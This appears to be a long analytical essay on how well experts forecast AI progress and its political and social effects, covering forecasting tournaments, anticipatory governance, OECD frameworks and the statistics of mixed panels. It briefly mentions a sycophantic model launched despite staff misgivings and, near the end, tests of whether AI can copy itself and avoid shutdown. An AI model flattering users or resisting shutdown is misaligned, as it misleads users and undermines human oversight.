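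*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), by the Forecasting Collaborative, is the largest test of social scientists specifically. It covered 12 monthly measures of American society, including life satisfaction, support for each main party, political polarization, and racial and gender bias. Each team received more than three years of past data and predicted the coming months for as many measures as it liked.

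| | First tournament | Second tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Start | May 2020 | November 2020 |
| Months to predict | 12 | 6 |
| Teams | 86 | 120 |
| Forecasts | 359 | 546 |
| Measures on which scientists beat all three simple methods | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The simple methods were the average of past values, a straight line through past data, and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds random changes like those in the past. The Collaborative also asked 802 members of the public to make the same forecasts in the first tournament. Social scientists were more accurate than the public on four measures and no better on the other eight.

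Beating all three methods at once is a demanding test. The scientists did better than the average of the methods on three measures in the first tournament and seven in the second. Their five clear wins in the second tournament were all on racial or gender bias. On political polarization, their errors were about twice as large as those of the straight-line forecast.

Political measures were among the hardest to predict in both tournaments. Data on party support came from large national polls, while the figures on bias, which were easier to predict, came from volunteers on a website, so poor data can't explain the difficulty. Measures that had fluctuated more in the past tended to be harder to forecast. The tournaments are fairly good evidence that some political trends are harder to predict than some other social trends, but they included no technical questions for comparison.

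The first year of COVID-19 was also a difficult period in which to test forecasters. Many teams started from the latest values, which the pandemic then disrupted. Their errors were larger in the first six months than in the next six, when several measures moved back towards normal. But the simple methods were tested over the same period and used no information about the pandemic.

About half the teams relied only on theory or intuition. In the first tournament, these teams were no more accurate than the public, but teams that used past data were more accurate than the public. Simple statistical models did better than complicated ones. Teams were also slightly more accurate if a member had published research on the subject or had entered a forecasting tournament before. Teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

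A researcher from the project defended the profession in PsyPost's *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists accuracy in predicting societal change* (2023), an article on a related study with similarly weak results. He said psychologists were more aware than the public of how uncertain such predictions are, and that social science still matters for policy. That seems fair, since someone who can explain how a bank run starts may be unable to say when the next one will come. Tournament forecasters are also given the questions, so their results can't show who would have thought of an overlooked failure path.

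Adding social scientists to AI risk assessments may well produce a better list of political dangers, but on this evidence there's little reason to expect their probability estimates to be much better than anyone else's. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) found that computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers differed only slightly in their forecasts about AI, and few of the differences were statistically significant.

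### Experts expected slower technical progress

Technical progress in AI can also be hard for experts to forecast. In 2025, LEAP asked its experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. The median forecast was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave a probability above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%.

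In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. A computer can check the proof step by step, and the community behind the checking software certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The median forecast of 60% earns a respectable Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.49 for an expert who said 30% and 0.04 for one who said 81%. The forecast was wrong about timing, because it implied that the proof almost certainly wouldn't come within about a year, and it did. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% a year, and most experts presumably thought the later years more likely. This fits the finding by Fye and colleagues that experts are better at predicting whether something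 will happen than when.

The forecasters have also underestimated AI progress elsewhere, so the one early proof may not have been just bad luck. In late 2025, the median forecast among LEAP's experts was that the best AI model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In an earlier study by the same institute, both specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

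The programming result is a little weaker than it sounds. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that this part of the test had only 15 problems. The new model had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them. Errors of this kind also aren't independent, since a forecaster who misjudges the overall speed of AI progress will be wrong on every test. Even so, all the errors are in the same direction, whereas in Mullins's collection of older forecasts, events were as likely to come early as late.

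Technical experts therefore underestimated progress in their own field, which weakens the idea that they have a special blind spot for politics. This error also affects political forecasts, because even an expert on government won't ask whether governments are ready for powerful AI if it seems decades away.

AI's effects on society may be even more uncertain than how fast AI will improve. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about growth and jobs in the United States. They also asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. This let them separate disagreement about the technology from disagreement about its effects, and they found that the experts disagreed mainly about the effects.

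In that rapid scenario, the experts expected annual growth of around 4%, compared with 2.5% in their ordinary forecasts. They expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall to 55% by 2050, from 62%, with AI responsible for about half the drop, or around 10 million jobs. But individual answers varied a great deal, much more within each profession than between professions. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but they differ so much that many of the experts must be making large errors about society, even though the scenario specified exactly how good the technology would be.

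### Who saw 2026 coming?

Two political events in 2026 make a useful check on earlier assessments, although two events are far too few to measure anyone's accuracy.

In February, Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitments to unilaterally stop training or releasing stronger models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with them. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that the decision was one of the grievances behind a public statement against the company.

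Several technical assessments had described how this could happen. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a close rival takes fewer precautions. Stelling and colleagues had warned that comparisons with competitors could weaken safety standards. Anthropic had written such a comparison into its 2024 policy, under which it might lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without proper ones.

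This path wasn't left out, but none of these three documents gave a probability or a date, so nobody can score them. Anyone can say afterwards that they saw it coming, and their critics can say the warning was too vague to use. If Stelling and colleagues had put a 40% chance on at least one leading company dropping its pause commitment by the end of 2026, readers could have learned something from the result.

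The second event was more surprising. In June the US president signed an executive order that ruled out any licensing requirement and called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare analysed the result in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

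Some people had expected the American government to step in. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the government would take charge of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that a government would restrict a model's first release by 2030. Both forecasts were about the right kind of event, but neither mentioned export controls, which governments normally use to keep weapons and advanced technology away from foreign rivals.

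Many of the policy specialists whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 had feared the opposite, that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. They may still be right about most regulation. But anyone who projected recent trends in early 2026 would also have expected a hands-off approach, because the same administration had repealed its predecessor's main order on AI safety and opposed state laws on AI. The simple forecasting rules that beat Tetlock's experts would have failed here. Those rules do well on average because most things don't change much from year to year, but they miss nearly every sudden change.

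Company frameworks had little reason to cover an event like this. They start from what a model might do and set out ways to prevent it, whereas the June order was something a government did to a company. Whether the order prevented or caused harm is a separate question. For a hospital or business that relied on one of the withdrawn models, the political decision mattered more that month than the model's test results.

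The episode also shows why political forecasts are harder to score. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, but the June order didn't settle LEAP's question, which was only about *initial* releases. OpenAI did limit an initial release at the government's request, but people could dispute whether its compliance was voluntary, since the government had just forced a competitor to withdraw its products. A forecaster who understood the politics could still lose points because of one word in the question.

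### The deepfakes that didn't decide the 2024 elections

Forecasters have overestimated political dangers too. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* came out in January 2024, with elections due in countries home to billions of people. The nearly 1,500 experts it surveyed ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Many people expected a wave of deepfakes, realistic fake recordings or images made with AI. A few days after the report came out, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

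The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later examined every case in *Wired* magazine's database of election deepfakes for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024). In half of the cases, nobody was trying to deceive anyone. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from their government. Most of the deceptive cases would have been cheap to produce without AI, by hiring an actor or editing a video.

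Other counts were also low. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections combined. They found no evidence that this material had measurably changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections.

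These sources are incomplete. *Wired* collected only cases that somebody had noticed, Meta was reporting on its own platforms, and researchers can't see most private messages. It's also very hard to tell whether one recording changed anyone's vote. But a wave big enough to swing several national elections would probably have left more evidence than this.

The technical part of the forecast was right. By 2024 almost anyone could make a convincing copy of a politician's voice. But forecasters wrongly assumed that this would make deception much more successful. Liars already had cheap methods that worked, and people mostly believe false stories that suit their existing views, whether or not the evidence looks professional. This was a social misjudgement, but it *overstated* a political danger, and many people outside computer science made it. In a spring 2024 Elon University poll, 78% of Americans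 thought AI abuse was likely to affect the outcome of the presidential election. Two of the people who did most to correct the mistake were computer scientists.

Another possible explanation is that the warnings worked. In February 2024, American regulators declared that existing law banned AI-generated voices in unsolicited automated calls, and 20 technology companies promised to help detect election deepfakes. Gordon and Helmer had worried about such self-defeating forecasts in 1964. The precautions may have stopped some deepfakes, but they can't explain why people who spread false stories mostly did so without AI, since the tools remained easy to get all year.

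Online manipulation did disrupt one national election that year. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence reports of a covert TikTok campaign for one candidate. Those reports were mainly about coordinated accounts and paid influencers, and had little to do with deepfakes.

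## What is anticipatory governance, and what has it achieved?

Social change is hard to predict, so some STS researchers would rather prepare for several possible futures than rely on a single forecast. They call this approach anticipatory governance. They developed it mainly for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at close to the scale of atoms, and international bodies have since applied the idea to AI.

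The problem they wanted to solve was a dilemma that the British researcher David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time the effects are obvious, companies, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A town council in 1900 could easily have kept cars out of the centre, but had no reason to expect smog and traffic jams. By 1980 the council knew about both, but keeping cars out was much harder because residents drove to work.

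Collingridge doubted that forecasting would help and advised choosing technologies that people could still change or abandon once they discovered a mistake. Supporters of anticipatory governance hope instead to make better use of the early years of a technology's development. Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham, in *Midstream Modulation of Technology*, point out that governments have usually intervened before research, by deciding what to fund, or afterwards, by regulating products. They have paid little attention to the research itself, where engineers make many small choices. Guston and Sarewitz (2002) had already proposed "real-time technology assessment", the study of how a technology will interact with society while scientists are still developing it.

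### Foresight, engagement and integration

In 2003 the US Congress passed a law that required nanotechnology programmes to study social effects, bring social concerns into research and seek regular public input. The National Science Foundation then funded two centres, including one at Arizona State University led by the political scientist David Guston, which received $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010.

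Barben, Fisher and colleagues set out the programme in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (2008). Selin's *Negotiating Plausibility* (2014) quotes their definition, in which a society learns to "collectively imagine, critique, and thereby shape" the questions that new technologies raise. In *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2010), Guston describes how the centre put its three main activities into practice.

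*Foresight* means developing several plausible futures for people to discuss. Staff drew on scientific papers to write short scenes about future products, and scientists removed the technical errors. The centre also ran three scenario workshops. One was for a laboratory designing a tabletop device to detect disease before symptoms appeared. Its scientists changed the focus of their research afterwards, though Guston doesn't describe the change.

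*Engagement* means involving the public. In spring 2008, ordinary citizens at six places in the United States discussed using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. Guston thinks they showed that lay people can make discerning judgements about an emerging technology. But the forum had no way to feed into a decision, and he asks who would run one "with the goal of directly influencing policy". The centre also held monthly science cafés, which drew 40 to 50 people.

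*Integration* puts social scientists to work alongside natural scientists and engineers.

Barben and colleagues argue that these activities depend on one another. Citizens need scenarios to discuss, scenario writers need scientists to correct them, and someone has to bring the public's concerns to laboratory researchers. This makes the programme expensive, and Guston warned in 2010 that the funding scheme behind both centres was due to end.

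Guston distinguishes anticipation from prediction. He traces the word to Latin roots meaning to take something in beforehand, and compares it to building a capacity. The aim, which he repeats in his later article *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), is for society to be able to manage technologies "while such management is still possible".

This distinction means that the forecasting record doesn't count against the programme, but it also makes the programme hard to test, because nobody can calculate a Brier score for scenarios without probabilities. The centre suggested that plausibility could complement or even replace probability in judging scenarios, but admitted that the concept needed more work. Probability is hard to avoid completely, because a centre that can afford only three workshops still has to choose which futures they will cover.

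### A sheet of paper in the laboratory

Integration is the best-documented part of the programme. Erik Fisher developed the method during 33 months with an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. He then organised a larger project, Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), in which ten doctoral students each joined two laboratories, usually in different countries.

The students watched the scientists work and met them regularly to discuss current decisions. At each meeting they filled in a sheet with four boxes: the opportunity for a decision, the considerations that bear on it, the alternatives, and the outcome. They told the laboratory what they had noticed and watched for changes. One of the ten students, the anthropologist Anthony Stavrianakis, filled in more than a hundred sheets at a laboratory in Basel.

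Stavrianakis describes the project from the inside in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)*. In his account, Fisher's model case began when a researcher called an experimental material "messy". It was the only material the laboratory's director had specified. After a few weeks of discussing alternatives with Fisher, the researcher chose one that was better for both the experiment and the environment. A project summary, *nanotechnology and society*, adds that Fisher hadn't tried to alter any decisions, only to make researchers aware that they could alter them.

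The project measured success by whether scientists changed what they said and did. The project description, *sociotechnical integration research*, distinguishes three stages. At first, social influences affect the work without anyone remarking on them. Then the scientists recognise them, and finally they take them into account when making decisions. The students could also compare early and late sheets to see whether scientists listed more considerations and alternatives.

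Fisher and Guston (2012), in *STIR*, report many changes of the second kind. One laboratory director began by saying, "We don't really make decisions around here." A member of the same study later finished an exercise with "I guess this really is a decision!" There were also practical changes:

- After a student asked about safety during a presentation, several researchers started wearing lab coats again.
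- A scientist who was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates switched from the wet cycle to the dry cycle, where he found that they did.
- A researcher called a discussion of waste disposal "a waste of time", but soon stopped putting nanomaterials in the ordinary rubbish. He called a meeting about whether they were hazardous waste, and the group couldn't settle the question.

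The last example is the most useful for risk assessment, because a conversation about one laboratory's bins revealed a gap in the rules for everybody. The others are modest, and the dishwasher study might have changed direction anyway. Both laboratories in each pair had a visitor, so the comparison couldn't show what scientists would have done without one. The students were also judging the effects of their own work, and Fisher and Guston were reporting to the foundation that paid for it. A year and a half after one study, the laboratory's director said that only some of the changes had lasted. He thought those were the ones connected with what a graduate student already wanted to research.

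### The antibiotic nobody would pay for

At the Basel laboratory, Stavrianakis worked with a researcher he calls Giovanni, who was looking for a cheap way to make an antibiotic against drug-resistant infections. One of their sheets came out roughly like this:

| Box | What they discussed |
|---|---|
| Opportunity | How to bring the drug to market |
| Considerations | Few drug companies invest in antibiotics, though they may once resistance gets serious |
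| Alternatives | Make enough for clinical trials and look for a drug company, or approach cosmetics companies, since the drug also works against acne |
| Possible outcome | A partnership with either kind of company |

A week or so later, a large drug company hired Giovanni.

In the exercise, Giovanni and Stavrianakis had identified a serious economic failure path, in which companies don't develop a drug until many people need it. But Giovanni already knew about it, and neither of them could change how drug companies invest.

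Stavrianakis concludes that the method served the scientists' existing goals. Fisher wanted to disprove the idea that social scientists slow research down, so changes that helped the research were the best ones to publicise. At a workshop in 2010, another student described a scientist who had decided against putting a human gene into a mouse because "where it comes from is a bit ethical". Fisher asked whether the thought had led to anything and said, "If there are consequences, I care". That was a reasonable demand from someone who had to show results, but it favours problems that one laboratory can fix.

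AI companies would probably meet the same limit. A visitor might help engineers notice that they are making a political choice. But staff at OpenAI had already noticed before launch that the sycophantic model felt wrong, and they lacked the power to stop the launch.

### "If and then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to the practice of imagining futures. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes a common slide in reasoning, in which a sentence begins with something that might be possible, such as "if we could stop people ageing", and ends with a duty that applies today, as if the possibility were already a fact. One campaigner for longer lives saw no difference between curing ageing and saving a patient with medicine, a view that makes anyone who doubts the research seem complicit in killing people.

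Nordmann has three complaints about this. It relies on people taking a prediction seriously merely because somebody has made it. It wastes scarce ethical concern on remote possibilities while present technologies go unexamined. And it judges a transformed world by our own values, which makes little sense because the people living there would have changed along with their technology.

Nordmann's later paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, addresses anticipatory governance itself. He accepts that firefighters should rehearse for a plane hitting a nuclear power plant, because planes do crash, but he objects to guessing what is plausible in a future that is itself only more or less plausible. His best example is fracking, an old idea for extracting gas that surprised energy experts because they were watching for new inventions. He recommends studying history and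 building institutions that learn quickly. In his view, people can still imagine different worlds, but as proposals to accept or reject rather than as predictions.

Guston replied that an "ethical ostrich that hides from the future" may help to perpetuate present injustices. A simpler answer is that a sufficiently terrible outcome deserves some preparation even if it's unlikely. Waiting for problems to appear, which Nordmann treats as a virtue, also leaves people stuck in the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Nordmann thinks it is hubris to look for the perfect moment to intervene, but a government can agree and still think that intervening earlier is usually easier.

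One of his examples of foreshortened reasoning in 2007 was the claim that criminal law would have to hold machines responsible if they became more independent. AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves are now ordinary products, so the condition has partly been met, but the legal conclusion still doesn't follow from it.

Nordmann's criticism does apply to some writing about AI. The argument for gradual disempowerment starts from the premise that AI will replace most human thinking, and a careless reader could forget that this is a premise. But Nordmann accepts the claim that the Netherlands will flood if current warming continues, because it leads people to ask whether the trend will continue and what could stop it. Kulveit and colleagues nearly meet that standard by proposing to track how many major company decisions AI makes.

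### Who pays and who owns

Another criticism is that public discussions and laboratory visits leave funding and ownership alone. This is awkward for the Arizona centre, which dropped two of its four planned research themes when it received less than half of the roughly $13 million it had requested. The dropped themes were environmental health and safety, and equity and political economy. The centre later replaced a theme on freedom, privacy and security with a recast one on equity and responsibility.

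Engagement can also serve the people promoting a technology. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that, for promoters, the problem is that public distrust could endanger funding and sales, so consulting the public is a matter of "enlightened self-interest". A company could sincerely listen to citizens' worries about its product without ever asking them whether it should own the patents.

The legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff proposed a remedy in her 2003 essay on "technologies of humility". She wanted experts to ask how they have framed the problem, who is vulnerable to a technology, who gains or loses from it, and what they can learn from past failures. A panel that has to say who gains and loses can't easily avoid discussing ownership.

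Guston argues in defence that nothing in anticipatory governance rules these subjects out. He lists licences, liability, patent law, treaties, standards and protest as options between going ahead with a technology and banning it. He also admits that the programme needs political coalitions and better incentives. His model for such a change is the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which encouraged American universities to patent and license publicly funded inventions by changing who could own them.

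### Did any policy change?

Guston's evidence of influence is mainly a list of contacts. The centre's staff talked to officials at several American agencies and in four other countries or regions, and received more than 50 foreign visitors. They also helped Phoenix's planning department prepare scenarios for the city's long-term plan. He doesn't name any nanotechnology rule that turned out differently because of this work. MacFarlane, a critic of the programme, complains that writing about it has typically focused on its perceived benefits.

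Nanotechnology did get more attention to safety than some earlier technologies. Bosso (2024) contrasts it with the synthetic pesticides of the post-war years, which had no comparable government-funded research into their risks. But the Arizona centre can't take much credit for that, because it cut its own theme on environmental safety. The revolution it was preparing for was also slow to arrive. Guston himself wrote that most nanotechnology on sale in 2010 showed little sign of one, so there was no great disaster or upheaval to test the programme.

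A clearer case of a changed decision comes from "responsible innovation", a related British framework that Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published in 2013. Three of its four parts, anticipation, reflection and inclusion, resemble the Arizona programme. The fourth, responsiveness, means that whoever runs a project must be able to change course. British research councils had already applied this approach in 2011 to a project on cooling the climate. Engineers planned to test a hose, held up by a balloon a kilometre above the ground, that would spray only water. An independent panel wanted more work on the social questions first, and the councils postponed the test. The project's leader cancelled it in 2012, partly because of a conflict of interest over a patent application.

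This was one small experiment, and public opposition also put pressure on the councils. Still, unlike in the laboratory visits, the project had to satisfy outsiders by a set date, and its funder was prepared to make it wait.

### The OECD applies it to AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has done some of the most prominent work of this kind on AI. Its 2024 *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. The framework retains foresight and engagement from the Arizona programme, but has no separate element for placing social scientists in laboratories.

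In *Steering AI's Future*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) apply the framework to AI. They too say that the objective isn't to "get the future right". Since July 2023, an OECD expert group has used literature reviews, discussions and public input to identify 38 possible future risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy responses. Its ten priority risks include races between developers, power concentrated in a few companies or countries, and institutions that can't keep up with AI. The group therefore did consider political failure paths, but its priority responses are vaguer than its risks. In the summary list, it recommends that governments "mitigate" races and concentrated power, which mostly restates the problem.

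Most of the other examples in *Steering AI's Future* are things the OECD or governments were already doing, sorted under the framework's headings. Norway's data protection authority, for instance, has run a "regulatory sandbox" since 2020, in which officials work with companies on new AI products before they reach the market. This is probably the closest thing to Fisher's laboratory visits, and it has the advantage that the visitor is a regulator. But it began years before the framework, so it can't be evidence that the framework works. Engagement has also become a looser idea. Perset and colleagues count blog posts and a LinkedIn community of over 30,000 as its most basic form.

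They acknowledge that the OECD's monitor of AI incidents relies on news reports, which they expect to be incomplete and possibly unrepresentative. They also write that citizens should be consulted only when their views can influence the decision, a condition the 2008 forum on nanotechnology would have had difficulty meeting.

Mostly more guidance has followed. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) reviews 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025 in which governments and international bodies looked for early signs of technological change, and notes how hard such signs are to interpret. *OECD Publishes Policy Paper on Anticipatory Governance for Responsible Innovation* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) reports that in May the OECD used the framework to review policies on synthetic biology. The OECD's definition of an AI system has had more direct influence, since the EU, the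 United States and others use it in laws or official guidance. But that definition belongs to the OECD's work on AI principles, which dates from 2019, and draws little on scenarios.

The most forceful tool in *Steering AI's Future* is the OECD guidelines' expectation that investors and suppliers, as well as developers, will put pressure on a company that causes harm. In 2023 Norway's $1.4 trillion wealth fund said it would ask the AI companies it owns shares in to show how they manage risk. Perset and colleagues compare this with the gold trade, where markets in London, Dubai, Istanbul and India require sellers to follow OECD standards. An AI company that gives the fund a poor answer may lose one shareholder, which is a weaker penalty than the loss of access to buyers that a gold dealer faces for ignoring the standards.

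## Do mixed panels make better assessments?

Laboratory visits and citizens' forums are slow and expensive. A cheaper way to broaden an AI risk assessment is to put people from more disciplines on the panel that writes it. The best-known argument for this is mathematical, and people often overestimate what it proves.

### When errors cancel out

Suppose three panellists each estimate a number and the panel reports their average. The diversity prediction theorem, which the social scientist Scott Page popularised, connects the panel's error with its members' errors:

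*squared error of the panel = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates*

The variance is the average squared distance between the members' estimates and the panel's average, so it measures how much they disagree. Here are three panels estimating a quantity whose true value is 20:

| Estimates | Panel's average | Average squared error of members | Variance | Squared error of panel |
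|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | 10 | 102.7 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 8, 12, 34 | 18 | 134.7 | 130.7 | 4 |
| 8, 12, 70 | 30 | 902.7 | 802.7 | 100 |

Variety helps only when errors offset each other. The second panel's members are less accurate on average than the first's, but one estimate is too high and the others are too low, so the panel misses by only 2 instead of 10. The third panel's members disagree far more, but the panel does no better than the first because the estimate of 70 is too high by more than the two low estimates combined are too low.

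The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Each member's error is the gap between their estimate and the panel's average, plus the gap between that average and the truth. Squaring this sum gives the square of each gap and a cross term. The cross terms add up to zero across the panel because the members' gaps above and below the average cancel. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) adds that the average also beats a randomly chosen member, in expectation, under many other measures of error.

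The equation is true of any set of numbers, so it can't show that a particular panel is good. Adding a member with an unusual estimate changes both terms on the right, so more variety doesn't always mean less error, despite the minus sign. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles. A panel must be right if every member is exactly right, but no amount of disagreement guarantees that.

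A second formula in Page's slides is more useful for choosing a panel. The expected squared error of *n* people's average is *B*² + Var/*n* + Cov × (*n* − 1)/*n*. *B* is the bias they share, Var is how much one person's error varies, and Cov (covariance) is how far two people's errors move together. In an invented example with no shared bias and a variance of 100, ten specialists from one field whose errors have a covariance of 60 would have an expected squared error of 64. Adding 90 more such specialists would reduce it only to 60.4. Ten people from several fields, with a covariance of 20, would have an expected squared error of 28.

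A mixed panel helps if its members' mistakes have different causes, but their mistakes about AI may have the same causes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that forecasts differed only slightly between professions, which suggests that computer scientists and economists share many of their errors.

If one panel member thinks of a failure path that the other nine missed, the panel can add it to the list. But if the panel averages its members' ratings, the other nine can outweigh one member's higher rating. So the case for mixing disciplines is stronger for finding paths that an assessment left out than for correcting ratings that were too low.

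Discussion can remove the benefit of a mixed panel, even when it makes one member more accurate. Suppose the only social scientist on the second panel gave the estimate of 34, then lowered it to 16 after listening to two engineers. That person's error falls from 14 to 4, but the panel's error grows from 2 to 8. Deference to technical colleagues is one reason to collect estimates before anyone talks. OTexts' *The Delphi method* also warns that meetings tend to make groups optimistic and overconfident, and recommends anonymity.

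### Choosing different panellists

Researchers have shown that changing the make-up of a Delphi panel changes its answers, but it is harder to establish whether it improves them. Förster and von der Gracht (2014), in *Assessing Delphi panel composition for strategic foresight*, compared a panel of a company's own people with a panel of outsiders. They found several significant differences between the two panels' evaluations and concluded that companies should consult them for different purposes. This is a reason to be wary when an AI company draws up its list of risks entirely in-house, although a difference between two panels doesn't show which was right.

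In *Surface- and deep-level diversity in panel selection*, Spickermann, Zimmermann and von der Gracht (2014) examined panellists' tendency to choose the ends of a rating scale in a Delphi study on the future of travel that combines several kinds of transport. Panellists' values significantly influenced how extreme their answers were. Expertise mattered mostly in combination with other characteristics, and the effect of environmental values depended on age.

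Choosing panellists by profession would therefore miss some of the differences that affect their ratings. Organisers might also mistake a habit of using strong words or numbers for a belief that the danger is greater. This matters for studies that average their panellists' answers, as the MIT Delphi study did. Using a median instead, as LEAP did, can hide useful answers. In the example above, the second and third panels both have a median of 12, which is unaffected by the useful 34 as well as the wild 70.

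### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters from June to October 2022. Participants made forecasts about dangers including AI, nuclear war and pandemics, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers offered money for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They used "catastrophe" to mean that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" to mean that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

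| Median forecast for 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the AI figures come from a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. About 30 AI specialists answered the AI questions. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

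Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the two sides. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where forecasts could not soon be proved wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

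Participants gave more mundane reasons. In comments on the institute's announcement, one described teams of a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames and waits of more than a week for feedback. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, quotes the superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who thought the persuasion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with, and believed he knew as much about AI risk as the specialists did.

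His complaint raises the question of who counts as an expert. The organisers had two analysts classify applicants by their publications and work history. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the specialists and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. The 12% may therefore reflect who signed up and stayed as much as what specialists in general believe. *Who is an expert for foresight?* (2020), a review of ways to identify experts, observes that people who run foresight exercises often take experts' abilities for granted, although researchers who study decisions are suspicious of those abilities.

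The two groups agreed more about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only in their final answer on how to spend $50 billion from scratch. A government deciding where to put its next grant could have used the panel's advice without settling whether the risk of extinction was 3% or 0.38%.

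By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation better than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat a simple projection of past trends.

This is the best evidence here that pooling forecasts works, but it also shows when pooling fails. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Averaging the two forecasts gives $4.00, which is worse than the superforecasters' figure alone, because both groups were too optimistic. On four measures of AI progress, specialists gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters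 gave them 9.7%, so the specialists' forecasts alone were better than a pooled forecast would have been. But nobody knew in advance which group to trust on which question, so combining the forecasts was a sensible precaution.

The accuracy scores couldn't resolve the disagreement about extinction either, because people who did well on the short-term questions were about as worried about the long term as people who did badly. The tournament mixed specialists with generalists rather than engineers with sociologists, so it is only indirect evidence about panels that mix disciplines.

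### Eight weeks on one disagreement

In April and May 2023 the same institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with 11 specialists who were worried about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

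At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants said their changes weren't due to arguments from the project. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so they hadn't simply misunderstood one another.

The researchers asked both sides to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group of testers would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

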